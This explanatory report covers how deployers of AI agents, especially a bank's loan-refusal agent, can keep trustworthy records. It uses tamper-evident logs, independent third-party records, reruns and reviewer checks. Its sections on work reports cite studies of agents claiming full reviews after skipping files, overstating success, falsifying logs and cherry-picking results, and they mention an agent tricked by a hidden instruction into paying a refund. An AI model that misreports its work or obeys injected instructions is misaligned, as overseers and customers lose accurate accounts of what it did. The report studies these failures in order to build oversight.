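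On the other side, Davies and Bearman cite work by Mayne and colleagues, who evaluated 18 frontier models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. An explanation can be useful in this way even if it is incomplete. If the loan agent's reasoning text emphasises short employment, an examiner has good reason to use altered files to test whether longer employment would have changed the result. The evidence would come from that test rather than from the text.

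The bank may not have the original text. Developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 11.5% contained any separate reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that someone else's software had already summarised it. A deployer that files such a passage under "reasons" is keeping a summary of an explanation that may not have been faithful.

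### Reports of work left undone

Checking what an agent did is easier than checking why, because a reader can compare its summary with the log line by line. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review, for example before a payments service went live, and asked them to report how much they had covered. The files contained no more text than each model could handle. The researchers planted defects in some files and generously counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

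| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects it missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and disclosed this | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The agents that disclosed a partial review missed the most defects, but their readers knew that somebody still had to review the remaining files. Similarly, an agent that read four of the six bank statements in a loan file writes a useful memo if it discloses that, and a harmful one if it writes only "I reviewed the bank statements."

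Smyth and colleagues built long, demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so a bank shouldn't expect these rates in routine lending. They suspect, but did not test, that training rewards agents for seeming to have finished, since a confident report takes less effort than the work and a grader may not check it.

The rates are lower in ordinary work but still high. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24%). Not all of these claims were untrue, because "unsupported" includes claims that went further than the evidence. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated success, typically by saying that a repair worked without evidence in the log.

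*Babysitting AI Agents*, a 2026 study of failures that users had described, classed 679 of them (10.3%) as misreports of the agent's own actions. One user found that an agent had said it had changed all 15 files but had left one unchanged. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation of a 2026 security incident in which some agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an evaluation in which research agents ran many near-identical experiments, submitted the best result and barely mentioned that they had chosen it. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the evaluators removed this selection. A loan agent could similarly calculate an applicant's income in three ways and put only the lowest figure in the memo.

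Agents' admissions of failure appear to deserve more trust than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build other agents, found that the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that acknowledged failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they fit the common-sense rule that people's admissions are more believable than their boasts. A bank could reasonably act on a memo in which the agent reports failing to reach the employer, while checking one in which it reports succeeding.

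### Asking the agent afterwards

An agent asked about a refusal weeks later has no memory of it. Unless the bank supplies the log and documents, the agent can only produce a plausible story about how such refusals usually happen. If the bank supplies them, the agent is interpreting the file, much as a new employee would. Calling its account testimony would give it too much weight.

An agent's own account can still be a useful interpretation. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent told a user that it had fixed a database, but the user restarted the system and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the user complained, and found that the code was throwing away every command it was supposed to run. But Yang and colleagues collected their cases by looking for agents that backed down, so the cases can't show how often agents defend a false claim or abandon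 a true one.

The deployer can also influence what the agent says through its standing instructions. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to say things it knows are false, when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. A bank that would rather not discuss its one-hour limit could tell its agent to blame missing documents. The auditors' rule that spoken explanations may clarify written evidence but not replace it seems right for agents' later answers too.

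Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, makes a similar point about business disputes, where the other side first asks who authorised the deal and within what limits. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but not for one that spends money, commits the business or advises customers.

### Sealing a log

Engineers often protect logs with fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

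Suppose the first entry in the loan agent's log reads "14:02, fetched credit report" and has the fingerprint 7c3a (shortened here). The second entry reads "14:03, looked up employer, previous fingerprint 7c3a". If an engineer later changes 14:02 to 13:02, the first entry gets a new fingerprint, which no longer matches the one recorded in the second. She would have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. Someone who controls the whole log can do that, so the bank should leave a copy of the latest fingerprint with an outsider, perhaps every evening.

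The seal protects whatever the software wrote, including anything false. If the harness never recorded a search, the remaining entries will still link together correctly. Kainan and Hershman favour signed logs but acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't establish that the contents are true or include every relevant fact. They also want the logs stored where the agent can't reach them.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the limits of sealing. They made a harness leave the model's reply out of its log in 14 runs and, in another 14, add a sentence the model hadn't written. All 28 logs passed the check of their fingerprint chains. The researchers also examined 16 widely available frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

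A log can be incomplete even if nobody has falsified it. SWE-agent, a popular harness for coding agents, rejects a reply if the model tries to make several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that 19 runs in one set of 28 had lost replies for this or a similar reason, though all 19 logs looked complete.

Even a careful reader can miss a change to an agent's log. Dai and colleagues gave logs to language models and to human volunteers. The models could name the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of the main runs. But when the researchers made one careful change to a log, the best-performing model detected it only about half the time, and the human panel 37% of the time. The experienced outsider described in the auditing standard could therefore understand an agent's file well and still not know that an entry was missing.

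### Checking the employer check

A second record that neither the agent nor its harness writes would settle the matter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out how to use one. A claim about an agent is "auditable" only if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

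Suppose the bank gives its agent access to an employment database run by another company, then announces that "our agent checks every applicant's employer". That claim is too vague to audit. A better one would be that the agent looked up each applicant's current employer before refusing them a car loan in March, as version 3 of the lending policy requires. An auditor could check this against the agent's log, the loan system's list of refusals and the database company's access log, which lists every lookup from the bank's account.

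The verdict can be that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that nobody can decide. Four refusals show how this works:

| What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's log and the database company's log both have a lookup for this applicant at 14:03, and the refusal followed at 14:05 | The refusal met the policy |
| The memo says the agent checked her employer, but the database company's complete log has no lookup for her | The refusal broke the policy, so the claim about March is false |
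| The memo says the agent checked, but the database company has lost its log for that afternoon | Undecidable, and the auditor names the missing log |
| The agent's log has 40 refusals, but the loan system has a 41st, with no lookup, from an account that staff can also use | Undecidable until another record shows who refused the loan |

One bad refusal disproves the bank's claim, but to prove it the auditor has to rule out refusals that nobody logged. Zhao argues this by comparing two possible versions of March. In one, the agent refused 40 loans and checked every employer. In the other, it also refused a 41st without checking, and the log left that one out. The agent's log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads nothing else can't tell which March took place, however well the bank has sealed the log. She therefore can't conclude that the records support the claim.

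This is why Zhao requires **coverage by an independent record**. The auditor looks in the database company's log for each lookup the agent logged, to see whether the reported checks happened. The auditor also takes each refusal from the list of refusals and looks for it in the agent's log, to see whether anything is missing. Financial auditors do the same when they ask a company's customers what they owe and then look for those debts in its books.

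Zhao also requires that any **approval cover the specific action**. Suppose the agent logs that a manager approved an exception for the $18,000 loan. If the only evidence is a click on "OK" in the agent's chat window, the auditor knows that someone used the manager's account but not what the manager agreed to. An approval in a separate system that names the applicant and the amount is much better evidence, though it still can't show whether the manager read the file.

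The remaining condition is that auditors test completeness separately from tampering. The fingerprints show whether anyone changed the entries, but only the outside record can show whether any are missing. Under the ISO definition, a record must be both complete and unaltered.

Zhao's proofs assume that the agent and its operators may leave actions out but never invent any, and that the independent records are accurate. Agents often report work they haven't done, so the first assumption is generous, but dropping it would only strengthen the case for an outside record. The second is more of a problem, because the database company could also lose entries or record the wrong applicant. Zhao's examples are hypothetical, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real deployment.

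Dai and colleagues tested a second record on coding agents. They kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the programs and files that changed as a result. In runs where they had fixed all the rules beforehand, comparing the ledger with the agent's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The ledger took up 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, or 2.78 times as much in the form the researchers stored.

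A second record can repeat a false result if it is made after the result has been altered. In another test, the harness changed a failed result into a success before either the model or the log received it, so a ledger of the model's messages contained the same false result. The separate record of what the programs had done revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. If the bank's software turned "employment confirmed" into "no match", the agent would honestly report that it found no match, and only the database company's copy of its reply could show that employment had been confirmed.

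Even a perfect access log proves only that somebody using the bank's account asked about this applicant at 14:03. It doesn't show whether the answer affected the decision, or whether the agent would have approved the loan if her employer had been in the database. The bank can use independent records instead of trusting the agent's account of its actions, but it still has to test the agent's stated reasons by giving it altered files.

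### Cashiers, traders and caseworkers

A bank might object that people also write self-serving notes and misreport their reasons. The loan officer never needed an outside witness, so requiring one for the agent looks like another double standard.

In many jobs, though, institutions already refuse to rely on the worker's word. A shop compares the cash in the drawer with the till's total, and often has someone other than the cashier count it. Banks have a separate office confirm a trader's deals with the other party. Barings Bank let Nick Leeson run both the trading and the settlement of trades in Singapore, and collapsed in 1995 because of losses he had hidden. Zhao gives the example of companies that have one person approve a payment and another make it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with football, where players don't call their own fouls.

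These controls exist because an honest mistake and a theft can look the same in a record with one author. They don't imply that the cashier or trader is dishonest. An agent that pays invoices or trades shares should be subject to at least the same controls as a person in that job.

The reply is weaker for doctors and caseworkers, who are often the only source of their own notes. A caseworker writes up a home visit that no colleague saw, and her employer accepts it. Requiring an outside record from an agent that interviews the same family by phone would be stricter than the human rule, but there are decent grounds for it. The caseworker can answer questions a month later, and her bad habits affect only her own cases, whereas a fault like SWE-agent's can remove entries from every file the same software handles. A second record is also much easier to make when all the work passes through computers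 than when it happens in a family's home.

For the loan agent, much of the second record probably exists already. Credit bureaus and database companies have reasons to log who looks up whom, such as billing. Before the first dispute, the bank needs to sign a contract that lets it obtain those logs, because these companies may delete an entry long before the applicant complains.

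## How replacing a person changes what a record must contain

Outside logs can show whether the agent looked up an employer, but nobody can call the agent as a witness. If a refused applicant sues two years later, her lawyer can question a loan officer under oath about why the officer never requested an exception. Other differences between the agent and the officer also affect the file. Somebody can alter the agent overnight, one mistake can spread to every application, and the agent has nothing to lose if its records are bad.

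### No witness to call

When a lawsuit is brought over a human officer's work, she remembers at least something about it, and a lawyer can compare her account with the file. An AI agent has no memory of a finished job, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of the lawsuit.

The loan officer's memory may be of little use after two years and several thousand files. The more serious objection is that the bank can rerun the agent on an altered file, which it can't do with her. If the agent refused a loan because an employer didn't answer within an hour, the bank can add an answer and leave the rest of the file unchanged. If the agent now approves the loan, the bank has probably learned more than a lawyer would by questioning the officer for a morning.

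To do this, the bank must have saved the items that *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists for an IBM test system: the case, the instructions, the model, the tools, the stopping rule and the state of the surroundings. For the bank, the surroundings include every reply from a database or an employer.

Software builders use the word "replay" for several different operations, which answer different questions:

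| Operation | What runs again | What the bank can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Only the surrounding software, which reuses the saved replies of the model and tools | What happened, step by step |
| Controlled rerun | The model, with the saved replies of the tools | How the model treats this file, or an altered copy of it |
| Live rerun | The model and the tools | How the agent would treat the applicant today |

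*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes playback, in which the software looks up a saved reply whenever a request exactly matches an old one, so the run comes out the same every time. But an altered request has no saved reply, so playback can't show what would have happened if the employer had answered. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that offers both playback and reruns, and warns that "re-running a prompt next month is a new experiment".

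Controlled reruns also have a gap, because there is no saved reply to a question the agent didn't ask in the original run. For example, after getting the employer's answer, the agent may ask a manager for an exception. The bank needs a rule for these cases, such as stopping the run there and counting it as "no refusal".

The same agent can also reach different decisions on the same file, because models normally choose each word partly at random. Customers could once remove most of this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely word every time. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed that setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026.

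A model's answers to the same question can vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

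The cause was other customers' traffic, which changes the size of the batches in which a server handles requests. Batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, and the order matters because computers round. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracts the big number, it gets 0, but if it subtracts the big number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the "seed" of the random number generator doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random choice of words.

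All 1,000 texts were identical when the software kept the order fixed. In a separate speed test, that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a scheme that slows down only the requests that need exact repetition, which might suit a bank that wants to be able to repeat its loan decisions but not its marketing emails. The vendor usually runs the servers, though, so the bank would have to negotiate for such a scheme.

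Decisions vary less than wording does. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran 100 invented cases of compliance alerts and data errors three times each on two models. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its most common decision for a given case 95.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 94.2% of the time. One different decision in three runs lowers a case's score to 67%, so these averages mean that roughly one case in six or seven got a split decision.

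The full path, meaning every tool call with its inputs and results, matched only 51.5% of the time for one model and 45% for the other. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But in one run it worded a search differently and found no history, while the searches in the other two runs found a record of 50 earlier cases. A log of tool names would not have shown this difference, so the bank also has to save the search terms and results.

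A single rerun therefore proves little. Suppose the agent refuses a borderline file 70% of the time, whether or not the employer answers. One rerun with the employer's answer inserted will end in approval 30% of the time, and the bank may wrongly conclude that the missing answer caused the refusal. The bank would learn more by running the file 20 times without the answer and 20 times with it. If the agent refuses 18 times in the first set and 2 times in the second, the 95% confidence intervals for its refusal rate are about 70–97% and 3–30%, so the missing answer clearly affected the decision. Refusal counts of 13 and 11 would be too close to show whether it did.

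*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses repeated runs to find the step that caused a bad outcome. The software goes back to one step, has the agent decide again from there many times, and counts how often the outcome is still bad. Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to be the cause. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which deciding again still changes the result. For example, if a hidden instruction in a customer's message tricks an agent into paying a refund, that step is the agent's decision to pay, since the payment just follows from it. Shah checked the method on artificial processes with known causes and did not cover tools that have real effects, so a bank that reruns refusals has to make sure the copy of its agent can't send the applicant another letter.

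Repeated runs may also show how much the agent's decision depended on chance. If the agent refuses an application 11 times out of 20 and approves it 9 times, with nothing changed, chance played a large part in the original refusal. A loan officer may have been just as close to deciding the other way, but neither she nor anyone else could have shown it. An application with such split results ought to go to a person for a fresh decision.

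All of this works only while the bank can still use the model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its full name, and requests to it now fail. A US lender that used it to refuse a consumer in October 2025 must keep her application until November 2027, but can't rerun the decision for the last year of that period. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in that model's name. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down general models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

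A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can be kept after the service shuts down. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't give the bank access to them. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. A bank could instead choose a model with downloadable weights and store a copy, along with the software and the kind of machine it ran on. Without one of these options, the notice period is the bank's last chance to rerun any disputed refusals and save the results.

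An agent's files need to be organized as well as saved. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from agents that develop trading strategies. When the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, a language model acting as auditor found all the required evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. Without that organization, the auditor found only 43.2% of the evidence in the same files, and none of the decisions could be replayed.

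Saved inputs also contain people's pay, debts and addresses. *Chronicle* (2026), a testing tool for agents, strips out sensitive values before it writes anything to disk. This is awkward for a bank, because an agent rerun on inputs with the employer's name removed is deciding a different case. The bank would have to keep the originals under restricted access and give most staff the stripped copy.

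### A new decider behind the same account

When a bank replaces a loan officer, a new name appears on the memos. An AI agent keeps the same software account when the vendor swaps the model or someone at the bank edits a line of its instructions. Either change may put a new decision-maker on every application by the next morning.

People change without notice too. A loan officer may get stricter after a bad quarter or a remark from her manager, and neither will appear in any file. With an agent, the bank can at least ask for a dated version of the model and write down each edit, so the agent could well be more consistent than she was. But the bank only gets that advantage if somebody keeps the version records, and it can't leave this to the vendor.

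Microsoft, for instance, scheduled automatic upgrades for some customers' GPT-4o systems from 9 March 2026, three weeks before the model's retirement date, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a site that tracks such notices. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for a service that stored customers' reusable instructions, and told customers to move the text into their own software. After that date, a bank that had relied on the service would need its own copies of its old instructions to explain a refusal from the summer.

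A version record must also contain what the software did, which may differ from what its builders intended. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* discloses two faults of this kind. The logs gave the temperature for Claude models as zero, but the requests had omitted that setting. When the software couldn't find a permitted decision in a model's answer, it recorded the last one on the list without marking it as a default. In a bank, the second fault could produce a "declined" decision that neither a person nor a model had made.

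For each case, the bank should keep the model name that the vendor returned with the reply, the settings the bank sent, and a pointer to the exact text of the instructions. It also needs a dated list of changes showing who made each one and why. Suppose an operations manager cuts the time employers have to reply from a day to an hour on 3 March, to clear a backlog. The list lets the bank find every later refusal in which the employer hadn't replied. Without it, the bank would see only that refusals rose in March, and might blame the economy.

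OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before they switch. The record should include the results. If the bank runs 500 old applications through both versions and the decisions differ on 30, it can check those 30 to see whether the new version is stricter with applicants who have short employment histories. It should also run the old version twice. If its two runs differ on 25 of the 500, a difference of 30 between versions is mostly ordinary variation. Presumably, few banks have a new loan officer redo her predecessor's last 500 files to compare their decisions.

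### One mistake, 200 files

Ten loan officers each handle 1,000 applications, 20 of which come from applicants who are paid every two weeks. One officer misreads their pay slips as twice-monthly and makes 20 errors. The bank then gives all 10,000 applications to one agent, which misreads the slips in the same way and makes 200 errors.

Mistaking pay that arrives every two weeks for pay that arrives twice a month can put a loan applicant over a bank's debt limit. A payment of $1,800 every two weeks arrives 26 times a year and averages $3,900 a month, whereas $1,800 twice a month is $3,600. If the applicant's debts would take $1,740 a month with the new loan, the mistake raises her debt-to-income ratio from 44.6% to 48.3%, above the bank's 45% ceiling.

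A defender of the agent could fairly object that the example assumes the agent has the bad habit. Suppose instead that each officer has a one in ten chance of having it, independently of the others, and so does the agent:

| | Ten officers | One agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average number of errors | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of no errors | 35% | 90% |
| Chance of all 200 errors | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |

The average is the same, but the agent is much more likely to make no such mistake. Officers who trained together share some habits, so the real gap is smaller. One correction to the agent's instructions may also fix every later file, while a bank with ten officers has to find and retrain the right one. This is a strong argument for agents, but the correction doesn't help people the agent has already refused. The bank can't correct their cases until it knows who they are.

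Written reasons are a poor way to find these errors. Suppose 1,500 applicants got refusal letters citing their debt-to-income ratio, and the misreading pushed 30 of them over the ceiling. Those 30 letters look exactly like the other 1,470. The memos may give the ratio as 48.3%, which a reader would accept because the division is correct. The remaining 170 errors are even harder to find. The bank refused some of those applicants for other reasons and approved many of the rest, perhaps for smaller loans than they qualified for. It doesn't have to give approved applicants any reasons.

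If the pay slips are saved, a clerk or a simple program can pick out every slip that covers two weeks and recalculate the income. This finds all 200 of the agent's errors, whatever the agent wrote about them. It would also find the officer's 20 errors if her files contained the slips.

The bank should keep both the original slip and the text the model received. Separate software may have turned the image into text and lost the words "every two weeks". The original is enough to correct the income, but the bank needs the text to tell whether the model or the conversion caused the error and needs repair.

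Rerunning the files unchanged wouldn't expose the mistake, because the agent would make it again. Khatchadourian warns in *DFAH-Bench* that an agent may repeat a decision because it keeps overlooking the same fact. Faulty logs can also look consistent. In the same study, agents completed 48 runs of simple reconciliation tasks, and their repeated runs agreed perfectly. The logs still agreed perfectly after Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each one, and later all the calls. A check for required tools caught the gap in only 24 of the 48, since the other tasks didn't require any. Comparing the logs with a second record, from the software that carried out the calls, caught all 48.

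### Who owes the account

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Under section 8.12 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, an agent must keep accounts of money and property she receives or pays out for the principal, and must give the principal those accounts. Agents must also tell the principal about material facts (LibreTexts, *Duties of Agents and Principals*).

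These duties are narrow. An estate agent must account for a buyer's deposit, but section 8.12 doesn't require her to record why she showed him one house before another. The duties still have some force. Maine law gives a person acting under a power of attorney 30 days to disclose transactions when the principal or certain others ask, or to explain in writing why she needs longer. Estate agents who misappropriate a client's money can lose their licence and face criminal charges, according to the trade association Oregon Realtors.

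The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, to which both consent. An AI agent is not a person, so it can't owe a duty to keep accounts, and it has no licence to lose. The deployer therefore has to keep the accounts of what the agent does with other people's money.

One view is that replacing the loan officer changes nothing, because the bank already answered for the officer: employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, describes preventing principals from escaping liability through their agents as one function of agency law. Regulators take the same position on AI. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is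 not an excuse for poor compliance".

The bank is answerable, as the reply says, but the officer also answered for her work, to her manager and perhaps to a professional body. If she thought a refusal was unlawful, she could decline to sign it or tell a regulator. When an agent replaces her, nobody fills that role unless the bank appoints someone. The record should therefore name who set the agent's limits, who may change its instructions and who can reverse its decisions. An agent that handles money also needs regular statements of what it received and paid out, which someone else checks against the bank account. Maine's 30 days would be ample time to produce them.

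### What a signature proves

Many organisations have a person approve what the agent proposes. This seems to restore both the witness and the licence holder, but only if the reviewer judges the proposal independently.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how erroneous AI advice affected doctors' diagnostic reasoning in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% did so. The group given advice with clinically significant errors planted by the researchers had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than the group given sound advice. These doctors had more training in AI than most reviewers will get.

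The trial used GPT-4o, an old model, and current ones should give bad advice less often. But reviewers may miss a larger share of the errors that remain, because it is probably harder to stay alert for a mistake that turns up once a week than for one that turns up every hour.

Deferring to good advice does help, however. *Tool to teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked with a custom AI system. Those who saw the AI's opinion first got 85% of diagnoses right and those who formed their own view first got 82%, compared with 75% using conventional resources. But their results were not statistically different from the AI's alone. The two trials are compatible, because a reviewer who mostly follows a good adviser will do better than she would by herself but may still miss most of the adviser's mistakes, which the bank is paying her to find.

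Some reviewers barely take part. The ICO spoke to 30 employers using automated recruitment tools and concluded that many were likely making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

James Alan Miller, an editor at TechTarget, argues that companies should record what the reviewer saw and what she accepted, rejected, edited or escalated. What she saw matters because if her screen showed only the agent's memo, with an income of $3,600 and a ratio of 48.3%, she could not have noticed the pay slip. The bank should save what the screen displayed and a list of the documents she opened.

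The file needs the agent's proposal and the final decision side by side, with her reason for any difference, to show what she changed. Ideally, she would also record her own provisional decision before seeing the agent's, so that the file shows where they disagreed and whose view prevailed. In the trial with 70 clinicians, those who formed their own view first did about as well as the others, so the bank would probably lose little accuracy, though it would lose some time. Agreement rates, including those that Doctronic must report to Utah, would also mean more if reviewers worked this way, because two matching opinions are better evidence when neither party has seen the other's.

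The record should also show when a reviewer opened and closed each file and how many cases she had that day. A reviewer who approves 240 refusals in an eight-hour day has at most two minutes for each. If a typical file has a dozen documents and a log of 400 entries, she can't have read it, even though she signed it. Staff may reasonably dislike being timed, since managers could use the times to hurry them, and an experienced reviewer may need only 40 seconds for an obvious case. The bank can partly meet that objection by using the figures to set caseloads and not to rank people.

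None of these entries shows whether she would notice a mistake. A reviewer who overturns nothing in 500 files may be working with an excellent agent, or may have stopped reading. The bank can find out by planting errors, as the researchers in Pakistan did. Suppose it adds 20 refusals based on misread pay slips to her queue and she catches 6. At that rate, she would miss and sign about 140 of the 200 errors in the earlier example. The bank has to remove the planted files before any letters go out. It should keep her score with the review records, because an auditor who has only the signatures will take them for 200 careful checks.

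## What laws, regulators and proposals ask of AI agents

A bank that plants errors in its reviewer's queue does so voluntarily. Lawmakers and regulators require much less record-keeping, and few of their rules mention AI agents. Some rules apply whether a person or a machine does the work, but others apply only when a machine takes part, so a bank that replaces its loan officer with an agent may take on new duties.

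| Rule | Who records what | For how long | Who may see it | If a person does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | The firm keeps orders, messages and other business records | Mostly three or six years | Regulators | The same |
| EU trade reports | The firm reports which algorithm decided | Five years | National financial regulators | The firm reports which person decided |
| EU AI Act | Developer and deployer keep automatic logs | At least six months | Authorities, on request | No such log |
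| UN rule on automated lane-keeping | The car records when the system takes over and hands back | Until newer entries replace old ones | Whoever national law allows | No record of who was driving |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developer and deployer keep what shows that they complied | At least three years | The attorney general; the applicant gets a disclosure | Nothing under this act |
| California's employment rule | The employer keeps data that went into or came out of the system | At least four years | State investigators, after a complaint | Applications and personnel files, also for four years |

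### Brokers and their agents

Suppose a customer emails a US brokerage firm asking it to sell 200 shares, and the firm's AI agent checks the account, places the order and replies. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require the firm to keep both emails and a record of the order, just as they would if an employee had done the work. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerage firms, calls its rules "technologically neutral" in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report. The chapter lists supervision and record-keeping among the duties that generative AI can affect.

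This standard applies the same rule to agents and humans, which has the great advantage of leaving no gap when an agent takes over. It works less well where the rule assumes a human. For example, the order record must identify the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who entered the order for the customer. A firm might keep recording the responsible broker's name, and a later reader could not tell the agent's orders from the broker's.

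The rules also cover business messages inside a firm. If two brokers discuss an order by chat, the firm must keep the chat. It is less clear whether one agent passing a task to another counts as a message in that sense, or whether an agent's reasoning text is a business record or just rough notes.

Neither the SEC nor FINRA has set retention requirements specific to AI, according to a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers that the technology firm Red Oak assembled in July 2026. The panel said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work (PYMNTS, *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms*, 2026).

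FINRA has offered suggestions about AI agents rather than new requirements. Its 2026 report, published in December 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that an agent's many steps of reasoning can make an outcome difficult to trace, and suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentioned storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. These ideas are sensible, but a firm that ignores them breaks no record rule. FINRA's separate post on agents, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of old ones.

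The 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more detailed but apparently no more binding. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of member firms have now told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns in its report that "limited auditability" may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human validation. Its suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A firm that followed the last suggestion would avoid much of the record problem, because its agents could not carry out the transactions that most need records. The agent in the example could then read the customer's email but not sell the shares.

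FINRA may be able to demand logs anyway. Its supervision rule requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. If an agent sells the wrong shares and the firm can't reconstruct how, the firm will struggle to show that anyone was supervising the agent. But FINRA can make this argument only after something has gone wrong, and by then the firm may have deleted the log.

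### One box for a trader or an algorithm

European trading rules deal with the missing name better. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report has a field for who in the firm made the investment decision and another for who was responsible for carrying it out. In the first field, the firm enters the person's identifier, or a code for the algorithm if an algorithm made the decision.

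The firm must give each algorithm its own identification code, use it consistently and never reassign it to another algorithm. When a person and an algorithm both help carry out a trade, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it chose in advance, so a trader can't attribute only her losing trades to the software.

This is a small example of a same-purpose standard. In both cases, the box lets a regulator find every trade that one decision-maker was behind, and the rule changes only what goes in it. Adding such a box to a loan file would cost almost nothing. It would be harder to decide when an agent has changed enough to need a new code, since editing one line of its instructions can effectively make it a new decision-maker.

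The code also identifies the decision-maker but doesn't explain the decision. Human traders don't have to give their reasons in the report either.

### Logs that people never had to keep

The EU's AI Act creates duties that apply only when an AI system is involved. Its main record-keeping rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, choose job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent that refuses car loans would fall under these rules because it assesses creditworthiness.

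Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. The stated purposes don't include helping a refused applicant to object. The article specifies what a log must contain only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and not for lending systems. Logs of remote identification must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last item is worth copying, because a lending log without it can't show which reviewer approved a refusal.

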